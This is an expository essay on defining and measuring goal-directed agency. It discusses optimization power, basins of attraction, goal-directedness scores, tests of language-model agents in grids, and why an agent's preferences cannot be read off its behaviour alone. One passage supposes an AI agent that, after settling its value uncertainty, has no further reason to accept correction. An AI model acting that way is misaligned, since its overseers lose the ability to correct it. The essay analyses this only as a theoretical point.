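More than one broader value can fit the earlier ones. Concern for ghosts could be a special case of respect for the dead, and the person might then start tending graves. It could also be a special case of concern for anything that can suffer, and the person might then give the money for the nightly meal to an animal shelter. Both explain the old habit equally well. One may be simpler, but it isn't obvious why people should give up part of what they care about to get a simpler description. For example, a utilitarian who once thought that promises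 mattered in themselves has lost that value, even if keeping promises is usually right under the new theory.

Suppose, though, that an agent expects its values to change as its understanding grows. Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, propose a rule for what it should do now. They are replying to the philosopher Laurie Paul, who argues that the principles of rational choice give no guidance about experiences such as becoming a parent, because people can't know what these are like beforehand. Steele and Stefánsson treat such an experience as a growth in awareness. Under their principle, Awareness Reflection, the current value of an outcome, given that a more aware self would value it at some figure, should be that same figure. If the only expected change is a growth in awareness, the probabilities of events will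 stay the same, and the agent doesn't mind which values it ends up with, this implies

v(outcome) = P₁v₁(outcome) + P₂v₂(outcome) + …

where v₁, v₂ and so on are the values the agent might have later, and P₁, P₂ and so on are their probabilities. For example, if someone thinks there is a 60% chance that a more aware self would value parenthood at 10 and a 40% chance that it would be 1, parenthood is now worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 1 = 6.4. If remaining childless is worth 5, the person should become a parent.

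One objection is that nobody could have meaningful probabilities for values they can't yet understand. Steele and Stefánsson answer that people can learn from others who have had the experience, and from how similar surprises turned out in the past. For example, someone who has changed careers before may expect the unforeseen parts of a new job to be moderately good or moderately bad.

Awareness Reflection applies only to future selves that are more aware and no worse in any other way. Becoming a parent may also change someone's fundamental values, and the person has to judge by their present values whether the later self would be wiser or merely different. Steele and Stefánsson's *Beyond Uncertainty* likewise takes an agent's basic values as given. Awareness Reflection therefore makes present plans consistent with the revisions an agent expects and approves of, but it doesn't determine which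 revisions deserve approval. An agent could approve of every step in a long series of revisions and still end up with values it would have rejected at the start.

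## Measuring whether an agent robustly pushes the world in a direction

We can know an agent's direction without knowing how much difference the agent makes. Nora would have the same direction even if she had no phone and no way to get anyone to visit. She might also get cake only on days when nothing goes wrong. We therefore have to measure the strength and reliability of a push separately from its direction, and most proposed measures depend on how we describe the outcomes.

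### Bits of optimization

To measure strength, Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts with a ranking of the outcomes and a way of weighing them, which can be as simple as counting. We find the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one that came about, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

optimization power = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one reached)

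With 16 outcomes, reaching the best one scores −log₂(1/16) = 4 bits. The fourth best scores 2 bits and the worst scores 0. Each extra bit halves the fraction of outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached.

If we count outcomes, the score depends on the language. Suppose a language has separate terms for the four best outcomes but only one term, "bad", for the other 12. We then count only five outcomes, so reaching the best one scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, although neither the agent nor the world has changed.

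We can avoid this by weighting outcomes by how probable they would be without the agent. If each of the 16 has probability 1/16, then "bad" has probability 12/16, and the best outcome scores 4 bits in both languages. Yudkowsky also describes the score as a measure of how surprising the result would be if nothing were optimizing. A language that merged the best outcome with the second best would still lower the score to 3 bits. That seems fair, because nobody using that language could tell which of the two the agent had achieved.

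We then have to work out what would have happened without the agent. Without Nora's phone call, the probabilities were 0.5 for no friend, 0.3 for the friend without cake and 0.2 for the friend with cake. These outcomes score 0, 1 and 2.3 bits respectively. Her average score without the call is 0.76 bits, because the friend sometimes visits anyway. With the call it is 1.00, so the call adds about 0.23 bits. We can't tell from a single outcome whether her call or luck produced it. By Tom's ranking, which puts the friend without cake at the top, a visit with cake scores only 1 bit.

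The score also leaves out part of the direction. Utilities of 0, 2 and 3 would give Nora the same scores as 0, 1 and 3, although she would make different choices with each set. If we know the utilities, we can instead score a plan by the share of possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high.

Commenters on the essay also objected that the score ignores the number of attempts, so a 10-bit result counts the same on the first try as on the thousandth. Yudkowsky accepts that effort needs a separate measure. Another objection was that a high score isn't always evidence that something was optimizing. If we know that any optimizer at work would achieve at least 100 bits, a 10-bit result is evidence against one, even though chance alone produces such a good result only once in 1,024 times.

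Another problem is that any outcome could pass for a goal if we don't know the ranking, just as any behavior fits some utility function. In Yudkowsky's example, someone tosses a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence. The result scores 30 bits for an agent that wanted exactly that sequence.

*Defining optimization* makes the same comparison but doesn't treat the problem as serious. Yudkowsky answers that we should assume a goal only if stating the goal and the agent's power shortens our total description of what happens. Naming the sequence as a goal takes 30 bits and saves 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter.

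### Utilities as code lengths

A utility function can also be stated in terms of description length. John Wentworth (johnswentworth, 2021) showed in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* that maximizing expected utility amounts to making the world as short as possible to describe in a suitable code.

A code gives each possible world a string of 0s and 1s. An efficient code gives short strings to probable worlds. If a model gives a world probability q, the ideal length is −log₂ q bits, so a world with probability 1/8 gets 3 bits. To build a code from a utility function, we make each world's probability proportional to 2 raised to the power of its utility u:

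q = 2ᵘ / Z

Here Z is the sum of 2ᵘ over all the worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The length of a world's description is then

length = −log₂ q = log₂ Z − u

Averaging over the worlds that an option could lead to gives

expected length = log₂ Z − expected utility

Since Z is the same for every option, the option with the highest expected utility has the shortest expected description.

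For example, if three worlds have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, Z is 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, and log₂ 7 is about 2.81. The code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. A coin toss between the best and the worst worlds has an expected code length of (2.81 + 0.81) / 2 = 1.81 bits, the same as getting the middle world for certain, because both options have an expected utility of 1.

A code is a language for naming worlds, so every utility function corresponds to a language in which better worlds have shorter names, and vice versa. We can't call a goal simple until we have fixed a language, because any world has a short name in some code. Yudkowsky's answer about the coin has the same weakness, since the goal would have a short description in a language with a one-letter word for that exact sequence of 30 tosses.

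Adding a constant to the utilities leaves the code unchanged, because Z changes to match. Doubling the utilities gives lengths of 4.39, 2.39 and 0.39 bits, which is a different code for the same direction. Each direction therefore has a different code for each choice of unit.

Splitting a world distorts this measure less than it distorts a count of outcomes. Suppose we split the best world according to whether the radio is on, which doesn't matter to the agent. Z rises to 11, and the lengths become 3.46, 2.46, 1.46 and 1.46 bits. Every length has increased by the same 0.65 bits, so the differences between options stay the same and the choices don't change. But the model's total probability for the best outcome rises from 4/7 to 8/11, so the probabilities do depend on the language.

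The expected length is the sum of the entropy of the actual distribution, which measures how uncertain it is, and that distribution's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model. The agent can reduce either one, so in general it isn't trying to make the world match the model. If the three worlds had exactly the model's probabilities, the expected length would be 1.38 bits, but if the agent got the best world for certain, it would be only 0.81 bits.

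If the entropy is fixed, only the match can improve. Physics gives a reason to treat it as fixed. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, someone forces a switch in an unknown position to 1, and the second law of thermodynamics requires one bit of entropy to go somewhere else, perhaps into a photon of waste heat. The person cares about the switch, not the photon. If the domain includes both, the total entropy stays the same, and the improvement comes entirely from a better match.

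A commenter on Wentworth's essay objected that the saving can be tiny. Suppose a world has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and an agent hates a random quarter of them and likes the rest equally. Picking out one state takes 100 bits, and picking out one of the states it likes takes 99.58, so complete success saves less than half a bit. The agent's optimization power would be the same, since −log₂ 0.75 is about 0.42. Both figures are small because bits measure how small the target is, regardless of how much the agent cares about hitting it.

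If there are infinitely many worlds, Z can be infinite, and then no ordinary code has the required lengths. This happens, for example, if each extra paperclip adds 1 to an agent's utility, without limit. We can still compare two worlds by the difference between their code lengths.

### Targets, basins and disturbances

An agent can score well when nothing disturbs it but fail as soon as something does. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) therefore includes recovery from disturbances in its definition of an optimizing system. Such a system tends to move from any state in a broad set, called the basin of attraction, to a much smaller set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. The system includes both the optimizer and what it optimizes.

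One of Flint's examples is a program that calculates the square root of 2 by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error. If someone overwrites the guess while the program is running, the program takes a different path but arrives at the same answer. Most programs would crash or give a wrong result after such a change. Flint allows any starting number, but the basin is smaller with the printed settings. A guess between 0 and about 15 leads to the positive root, while a guess of −1 leads to the negative root.

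De Blanc's five-cell corridor shows why disturbances matter. The goal is to stand at the right end. One agent follows a script, "take four steps right, then stop", and another follows a rule, "step right until you see the end". Starting from the left end, both take the same four steps and score log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, if all the cells count equally. Now suppose someone knocks each agent back one cell after its second step.

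| Agent | Cells without the knock | Cells with the knock | Score with the knock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, back to 2, 3, 4 | 0 bits |
| Rule | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, back to 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2.3 bits |

The script fails by one cell, and the agent doesn't notice. The rule needs one extra step.

Varying the starting cell would not have exposed this weakness, because the script works from every cell. From cell 3, for example, the scripted agent reaches the end in two steps and then walks into the wall twice. To see the weakness, we have to treat the number of steps left as part of the agent's state. With five positions and zero to four steps left, there are 25 states, and the agent reaches the end from the 15 in which the cell number plus the steps left is at least 5. The knock moves it from cell 3 with two steps left, which is inside the basin, to cell 2 with two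 steps left, which is outside. The rule doesn't count steps, so it works from all five positions no matter when the knock comes.

The rule can fail too, for example if someone builds a wall across the corridor or swaps the agent's controls for left and right. So a claim that an agent's push is robust has to specify which disturbances it withstands. Calling them "small" isn't enough, because distances depend on the basic terms, as they did for the weather.

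Bacteria follow a rule much like the one in the corridor. In *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, Wentworth describes how *E. coli* finds sugar. The cell keeps swimming while the sugar concentration is rising. If the concentration is falling, the cell stops, tumbles and sets off in a random direction. Each measurement of the concentration is very noisy, but if someone drops a sugar cube into a tray of these bacteria, they soon converge on it without needing a plan or a map of the tray.

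### Wanting in the behaviorist sense

Nate Soares uses a similar test. He says an AI system "wants" an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacle. He isn't making a claim about the system's feelings or inner workings. A blender that blends apples doesn't want to blend them, but we might reasonably start to describe it as having a goal if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry for apples and plugged itself in.

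Soares also argues that wanting in this sense goes together with the ability to complete long tasks. Unexpected obstacles keep disrupting long plans, so an agent that completes long tasks has to keep returning to the same target.

One objection is that a system can overcome obstacles without having a target of its own. A satnav works out a new route after every wrong turn, so it keeps the driver heading for whichever address the driver enters. The driver and the satnav together push toward an address, but the satnav alone doesn't push toward any particular one. Soares would reply that nobody can write out a complete plan for a long task in an unpredictable world, so someone has to keep consulting the system as events unfold, and the combination of person and system then wants the outcome. This is right about the combination, but it leaves open what the system would do without the person.

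Some evidence suggests that agents that adapt better are also better at completing long tasks. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2025) describes simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability for AI agents. Results on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, had a correlation of 0.95 with results on SWE-Bench, a set of software-repair tasks. This may only be because more capable systems do better at both. The correlation also doesn't show that any system pursues the same outcome from one task to the next, so it doesn't answer the satnav objection.

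### A ball in a bowl and a bomb

A ball in a bowl rolls to the bottom from anywhere inside, and rolls back if someone nudges it. By Flint's definition this is an optimizing system, though a weak one, because a barrier across the slope would stop the ball. A robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier. But the robot also adds new ways to fail, since changing a few of its memory cells could disable it or make it carry the ball to the top. Flint calls a system "retargetable" if a microscopic change can give it a new target, which is true of the ball with the robot but not of the ball alone.

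The ball's optimization power depends on the baseline. If the ball could be at any of 16 equally weighted positions, it scores 4 bits for reaching the lowest one. If the baseline includes gravity, it scores 0 because it would have reached the bottom anyway. Yudkowsky makes the related point that if a coin always lands heads, we can just say so without supposing that it wants to. Attributing a goal is more useful when we can predict where something will end up but not the steps it will take. *Defining optimization* calls cases like the ball "boring" optimization, since surprise is usually why people care about optimization.

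A bomb has a much larger effect than a ball, but its push isn't robust. Suppose a saboteur leaves a time bomb under a bridge that otherwise had a one-in-a-million chance of collapsing that day. If the bomb destroys the bridge, the collapse scores about 20 bits for anyone who wanted it. But if someone moves the bomb to a field beforehand, it explodes there and the bridge survives. A guided missile blown off course by wind would steer back toward the bridge. The saboteur might come back with another bomb, so a system that includes the saboteur could be an optimizing system even though the bomb isn't.

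We could give the bomb an easier target, "the bomb has exploded somewhere". It reaches this target from many places, even if turned on its side. But Flint's definition requires the target set to be small compared with the basin, and there are vastly more ways for the pieces to be scattered than for the bomb to be intact. For a similar reason, Flint considers the whole universe, as it becomes more disordered, an extremely weak optimizing system at most. In a language with only the terms "intact" and "exploded", the target is one of two states, and the bomb looks much more like an optimizing system. So the definition needs a way to compare the sizes of sets, just as optimization power needs a way to weigh outcomes.

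### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, proposed a formal score for how well a goal explains behavior. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to something when this helps us predict what it does. Whereas Wentworth turns a utility function into a model of the world, their method turns it into a model of the agent's behavior:

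1. Choose the decisions to examine and the target variables that the utility depends on.
2. For each level of expected utility the agent could achieve, find the most random way of behaving that achieves it.
3. From these, take the one that best predicts what the agent actually does.
4. Subtract the accuracy of a guess that treats all the available actions as equally likely.

Accuracy here is the average log probability that the prediction gave to the agent's action. The prediction uses the most random (highest-entropy) behavior so that it assumes nothing about the agent beyond its goal and competence. For a single decision, this gives each action a probability proportional to e^(β × expected utility). When β is 0, the agent acts at random, and when β is large, it almost always picks the best action.

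In their example, cheese lies to the left or right of a mouse with equal probability, and the mouse moves toward it 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth 1 and missing it is worth −1. The best prediction gives "toward the cheese" a probability of 0.8. Using natural logarithms, its accuracy is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moved toward the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions.

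A mouse that always went left would score 0. It would get the cheese half the time, but knowing where the cheese was would not help anyone predict its moves. A time bomb that explodes regardless of what is nearby would also score 0. The formula doesn't determine what counts as a decision. If we treat rolling left or right as the "decision" of the ball in the bowl, the ball scores the full 0.69, because it always rolls toward the bottom.

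Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by any nonzero number, leaves the score unchanged. The score depends on the direction but not on its sign, so a mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one can make the score negative for agents that do worse than random. An agent always scores 0 for a target it can't affect.

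If the utility function is unknown, we can take the highest score over all utility functions of the target variables. For the mouse, there are effectively three to try: wanting the cheese, wanting to avoid it and being indifferent. If an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow is provably at least as high as its score for next week. Evidence of a distant goal should therefore also appear in the scores for earlier states.

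They tested the score in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid with a goal in one corner, a cliff along the top edge and a wind that sometimes blows the agent toward the cliff. The more often an agent moved at random, the closer its score came to 0. They then enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four along each of two edges. As the goal grew, ideal agents' scores for it fell, because many ways of behaving do well when the goal is easy. But the scores stayed high when the method could choose any utility function over squares, because these agents always headed for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal predicted that behavior better than the full goal did.

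The score depends heavily on the choice of target variables. If they include the agent's own actions, every agent that behaves predictably, like the person tapping the table, gets the maximum score. If the target variables leave out what the agent is pursuing, the score can be misleadingly low.

The score also depends on how finely we divide the mouse's actions. Suppose "away from the cheese" covers three different moves that the mouse makes equally often. If we list them separately, the mouse has four actions, and a random guess has an accuracy of −1.39. The best prediction has an accuracy of −0.72, so the score rises from 0.19 to 0.67, although the mouse behaves exactly as before.

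MacDermott and colleagues also note that the score applies only to the conditions in which we observe the agent. In the undisturbed corridor, the script and the rule produce the same four steps, so no score based on those steps can distinguish them. To find out whether a push is robust, we have to disturb the agent or use what we know about how it works.

### Tests on language models

Failing to reach a goal may show a lack of ability instead of a lack of effort. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare an agent's performance with what it could achieve by making full use of its abilities:

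goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use of abilities − random)

For example, suppose an agent choosing at random would build a tower 15 cm tall on average, and one making full use of its abilities would build a tower of 17 cm. An agent with those abilities that builds a 16 cm tower scores 0.5. To estimate an agent's abilities, the researchers tested it on each part of a task separately, such as measuring a block with a noisy ruler. In some tasks, they replaced 20% of the agent's actions with random ones and added distracting passages from Wikipedia.

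Most of the eight models tested in March and April 2025 fell short of full goal-directedness. A common fault was taking too few measurements when measuring was only one part of a larger task. Prompts meant to motivate the models helped only a little. Because the formula adjusts for ability, it measures how fully an agent uses its abilities, not how reliably it pushes the world toward its goal. A weak agent can therefore get a perfect score while rarely reaching its goal.

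In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied one model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through grids toward a goal square. The model saw the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time. The grids came in five sizes, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15, and six wall densities. For each combination of size and density, they used 10 grids and ran the model 10 times on each. A run ended when the model reached the goal or had taken 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest path.

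On the smallest grids, 97.3% of the model's steps were on a shortest path, compared with 78.7% on the largest. The figure was 100% with no walls and 66.6% in full mazes. Even 66.6% is far better than chance, because only one of the four possible steps is right in a maze without loops.

They also reflected the grids, rotated them by 90 degrees, and swapped the start with the goal. A reflection or rotation changes how the grid looks as text but not how hard it is, so an agent that is heading for the goal should do equally well. They found no significant difference in any of these tests.

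The model was less reliable when a grid contained something that looked like a goal. When it needed a key to open a door, it succeeded every time. When the door was removed, leaving the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong steps were toward the key. In another test, one of two equally short paths had a useless key on it, and the model collected the key in 67.3% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% in matching grids without a key. One suggested explanation is that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games.

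Some wrong steps could have been reasonable given what the model believed about the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 57.9% of the steps that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Some of these matches could be luck, because in an open grid two of the four steps often lead toward the goal. The reconstructions also predicted the model's steps less well overall than the real grid did (82.5% compared with about 87%). Beliefs that guided the model should predict its steps at least as well as the real grid does. Arghal and colleagues attribute the gap to reducing a blurry reconstruction to single positions for the model and the goal. Allowing several candidate positions improved the fit, but also made it easier for a step to count as right.

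The model did much worse when fog hid each square until the model came near. Squares stayed visible once revealed, and the model had a record of its earlier moves, but it still retraced its steps, walked into walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a more powerful model, also retraced its steps and returned to known dead ends. Both models tended to reason about their current position and ignore what they had already tried.

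## Finding what in an agent sets its direction

Even if tests show that an agent robustly heads for the goal square in a grid, we may not know what to change in the agent to make it head for a different square. tsvibt therefore separates two kinds of answer to the question of what an agent's values are. Descriptive values summarize how the agent behaves or works inside. Specifiable values also show how someone could alter the agent, or the process that produced it, so that it pushes the world in a different direction they choose.

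A description of an agent's goal is enough for some purposes, such as helping a neighbor dig a pond. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) formally defines what it is to behave as if pursuing a goal, using only a system's external behavior. But two systems that behave alike may have to be changed in different ways. Suppose two thermostats each keep a room at 20°C. One has a dial, and the other has a metal strip whose shape fixes the temperature. Someone who wants 22°C has to turn the dial on the first but replace the strip in the second.

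### A utility function in a box

Specifying values looks easy in the textbook model of an agent, where a component (the box) scores the possible worlds. If a gardening robot's box gives 1 to worlds with ripe tomatoes and 0 to the rest, the robot grows tomatoes. We can make it grow beans instead by changing the scores.

This assumes that the list of worlds is already complete. Suppose the robot learns that some tomatoes carry a virus that ruins the neighbors' crops. Like Nora when she learned about the twins, it has one number where it now needs two. Something that isn't in the box has to supply them, perhaps a map between models like de Blanc's or a habit of asking the gardener. That also helps determine what the robot does, so someone who changed only the scores would specify only part of the robot's direction.

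tsvibt (2023), in *A hermeneutic net for agency*, adds that a utility function captures only part of what we mean by wanting. The example is an agent that believes it is flawed, perhaps even in the way it corrects its flaws, and wants its makers to put it right. One could try to represent this with uncertain utilities. If the agent is 90% sure that a world is worth 10 and thinks there is a 10% chance that it is worth −100, the world has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1, and the agent avoids it. But once the agent has settled these probabilities, it has no further reason to accept correction, even if it used a faulty method to settle them.

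### Criteria for an answer

Humans have no obvious box that sets their direction, so in a 2023 essay tsvibt asks more generally what determines a mind's ultimate effects. He rejects some answers as true but useless, such as that all the mind's neurons or transistors, together with its environment, determine its effects. Similarly, a list of the neurons that fired wouldn't help someone who asks why you moved your hand like that.

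Another way is to run the mind, observe its effects, adjust it and run it again until the effects are right. If we could do this, we wouldn't need to understand the mind. But we can't check every case even for a program that sorts lists, because twenty different items can come in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders.

A useful answer would identify some element of the mind that meets several conditions:

- If the element were different, the mind's effects would be different.
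- It determines the effects comprehensively, so that other parts of the mind don't override it and it survives when the mind revises itself.
- It is small compared with the whole mind.
- People can work with it in terms of the things they care about.
- People can know that it plays this role.

A fixed habit often fails the second condition. For example, someone who loves snacks but has a habit of never opening the fridge after nine may start keeping snacks in a drawer, and the habit will then have little effect on what they eat. The whole mind meets the first two conditions but not the third. A single connection in a neural network is small, and changing it may change the effects, but nobody's concerns are about the strength of a connection.

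The element that determines a mind's effects might be a tendency, a criterion or a way of handing over control, and needn't be an object with a location. Similarly, a computer's addition may not happen in any single place, since it can involve the processor, the memory and the code. tsvibt also allows that some minds may have no small set of elements that determines their effects.

The element also has to keep its role as the mind grows. A mind whose makers governed every detail would be nearly useless, because it couldn't have ideas of its own. But if it does have them, the fact that its makers built it doesn't explain what will determine its effects after it has learned things they don't know.

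### Control systems

One objection is that control theory already explains what sets an agent's direction. A control system compares something it senses with a reference value and acts to reduce the difference. On this view, a mind and its body are a hierarchy of many control systems, in which higher ones set the reference values of those below. A person's purposes are these reference values, from quenching thirst to pursuing a political ideal.

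For a thermostat, this is a good answer. The dial is small, turning it reliably changes the temperature, and we know what it does. But we know this because someone designed the thermostat to control temperature and put the reference value on a dial. With a person, we would have to find the reference values and work out how they combine, where they come from, and where the person got the language for stating them. "The village has clean water" can't be a reference value for someone with no concept of a village.

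This reply doesn't show that the theory is false. Minds could turn out to be hierarchies of control systems, and finding the top of the hierarchy would then be a lot of progress. tsvibt doubts that they are, because control systems, like neurons, are probably the wrong kind of thing for human concerns to be about. That seems hasty, since a reference value such as "20°C" is about something people care about, even if the mechanism that holds it isn't.

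### One policy, many goals

If we can't find the right part of the agent, we might try to work out its goal from its behavior. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show that this requires assumptions we can't get from the behavior itself. They divide an agent into a reward function, which gives every action in every situation a score from −1 to 1, and a planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, a description of what the agent does in each situation. They assume the observer already knows the whole policy, so watching the agent for longer wouldn't help.

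Suppose Nora phones her friend every Sunday to mention the bakery, even on the first Sunday of the month, when it is closed. All of these readings fit her policy:

| Reading | What Nora wants | How she plans |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Visits with cake | Well, but she forgets the monthly closure |
| Reversed | No visits with cake | As the sensible planner would for the opposite goal |
| Greedy | To do exactly what she does | Perfectly |
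| Anti-greedy | To do anything else | As badly as possible |
| Indifferent | Nothing | She follows the same policy whatever she wants |

Any reward function fits Nora's policy, because we can pair it with a planner that ignores rewards and does what she does.

How to help her depends on which reading is right. On the sensible reading, a helper should remind her about the closure. On the greedy reading, she is already doing as well as she can. On the reversed reading, the helper should keep her friend away. Suppose the helper must either invite the friend or keep the friend away, and the right choice scores 1 and the wrong one −1. A helper who picks one could score 2 less than the best choice, a loss of 2. Tossing a coin scores 0 on average, a loss of 1 on either reading. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no strategy can guarantee a loss of less than half the largest possible loss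 if every reward function is possible.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a reading by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of it. Suppose the sensible reading takes 10,000 bits. A program can calculate Nora's policy by applying that reading's planner to its reward function, then construct the greedy, anti-greedy and indifferent readings from the policy. If this takes 50 more bits, each of the three takes at most 10,050 bits. The reversed reading only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one for the planner and one for the reward.

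The argument so far shows that the sensible reading can't be much simpler than the others. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that it is considerably more complex, because it has to include information that isn't in the policy, such as which actions are mistakes and how bad they are. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to state how strong this bias is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to describe how people disagree about what counts as irrational, and how some change their minds when they hear an argument, as happened in a study of the Allais paradox.

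One objection to this conjecture is that the shortest program that produces Nora's behavior might itself contain her wants and planning mistakes, because the behavior comes from a brain. The sensible reading would then be the simplest, and the greedy and indifferent ones would be slightly longer because their programs would have to calculate her policy first. Armstrong and Mindermann give reasons to doubt this but don't rule it out.

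Even so, the reversed reading would be only slightly longer than the sensible one. If each extra bit halves a reading's probability and the minus signs add 5 bits, the reversed reading is 1/32 as probable as the sensible one. A helper might reasonably accept that risk when arranging a visit, but not when the stakes are high.

We can also add two cancelling reversals to any physical law. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why this doesn't trouble physicists. If two theories make exactly the same predictions, it makes no practical difference which one they use. The two minus signs in Nora's case also cancel when we predict what she will do. But a helper deciding what would be good for her uses her reward function without her planner, so nothing cancels the minus sign in it.

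Requiring the goal to be much simpler than the behavior it explains would exclude the greedy reading, because a reward for "exactly what Nora does" takes about as long to describe as her whole policy. But it wouldn't exclude the reversed reading, because "no visits with cake" is as short as "visits with cake". Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help either, because the indifferent planner never has to use a reward function and so runs about as fast as the policy itself.

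Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we need "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely and what counts as approximately rational. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

### Looking inside

Different algorithms can produce the same action for different reasons. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, kings over tens. Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. This is unlikely, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. Perhaps she wants money and has judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants to seduce Bob by letting him win, and has judged from his confidence that he will.

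If Alice is a program, we can look at how she decides. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. The first seems to want money and the second seems to want Bob.

We can conclude this only if we know what the program's variables stand for. A variable named "chance of winning" could hold some other quantity, and a brain's variables don't come with names. So we have to interpret the agent's internal language before we can read its goal. We might do this by watching how Alice plays when she knows Bob's cards, but Armstrong and Mindermann point out that we bring many assumptions to any such interpretation of human behavior.

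Changing an agent's behavior may not change its values. Suppose a manipulative advertisement makes someone buy a product. Perhaps the person now wants the product, or perhaps their wants are the same and the advertisement has overridden them. Both accounts fit what the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest detecting the second case by checking whether the new behavior scores badly on the original reward function. This requires us to know that function. It also might count taking control away from someone who plans badly as helping them, because doing so could raise their score.

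### Ascribing utility functions to physical objects

Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, starts from a description of a world that doesn't identify which parts are agents. The world is a cellular automaton. Each cell is in one of a finite number of states, and a rule determines every cell's state at the next step. An object is a pattern in a finite set of cells at a particular time. A utility function assigns a number to each complete history of the world.

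Oesterheld treats each utility function u as a hypothesis about why the pattern is there, namely that someone chose it in order to maximize u. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(u | pattern) = P(pattern | u) × P(u) / P(pattern)

P(u) is higher for simpler utility functions, and P(pattern | u) is higher for patterns that serve u well.

Suppose we find a pattern that gathers pebbles into a pile. It is one of 1,000 patterns that could have filled the same cells. Ten of them are good at gathering pebbles, so someone who wanted a pile would choose each of these ten with probability 1/10. All 1,000 increase disorder equally well, so someone who wanted disorder would choose each with probability 1/1,000, as would someone who didn't care what happened.

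| Hypothesis | Prior probability | Probability of this pattern | Posterior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a pile | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.92 |
| Wants disorder | 0.4 | 0.001 | 0.04 |
| Doesn't care | 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.05 |

The pattern also increases disorder, but this is weak evidence of a goal because any other pattern would have done the same. Most patterns in such a world serve no particular goal, and Oesterheld expects the "doesn't care" hypothesis to get nearly all the probability for them.

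This method avoids the reversed reading by assuming that whoever chose the pattern was approximately rational, which is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann call for. The assumption suits a simple pebble-gatherer better than a person with systematic biases, whose mistakes the method could count as goals. Although the method starts from an object's physical structure, it can't distinguish the two versions of Alice if they would act alike in every situation, because someone who wanted money would have no reason to choose one version over the other.

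The result is a set of weighted utility functions, which Oesterheld averages to measure the object's welfare. Doubling one goal's utilities changes the direction of the average, as with the mixtures of Nora's and Tom's preferences.

Oesterheld acknowledges that the priors are subjective and that nothing beyond the pattern makes one goal the true one. Nobody could compute the formula exactly. It also requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about which theory is correct. Trivial objects with trivial goals might dominate the total when we add up welfare over every object in the world.

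### The language in which simplicity is measured

Both approaches need a programming language in which to measure length. Suppose we switch to a language with no short word for "pebble", so that "wants a pile" takes 10 more bits to describe and the other hypotheses take the same number as before. The prior probability of "wants a pile" falls by a factor of about 1,000 relative to theirs, and its posterior probability falls from 92% to about 1%. We would now conclude that the pattern probably doesn't want a pile of pebbles, even though the pattern itself hasn't changed.

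A larger and more intricate pattern could provide enough evidence to overcome a handicap of 10 bits. But the readings of Nora's policy all predict her behavior perfectly, so if a language favors one of them, no further observation of her behavior can correct that.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that their result fails in some languages, such as one with a single symbol for the sensible reading and extremely long descriptions of all the others. The lengths of a reading's shortest descriptions in two languages differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be as large as we like. They therefore restrict the result to "reasonable" languages, in which the steps that turn one reading into another add at most c bits, and they rely on intuition to judge how small c should be.

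The simplest reading can still differ among the remaining languages. Suppose a language has a built-in command for choosing the option with the lowest score but none for choosing the highest. In that language, an agent that does as badly as possible is slightly simpler to describe than one that does as well as possible. As with "rainy" and "Minnesotan", a term that is compound in one language can be basic in another.

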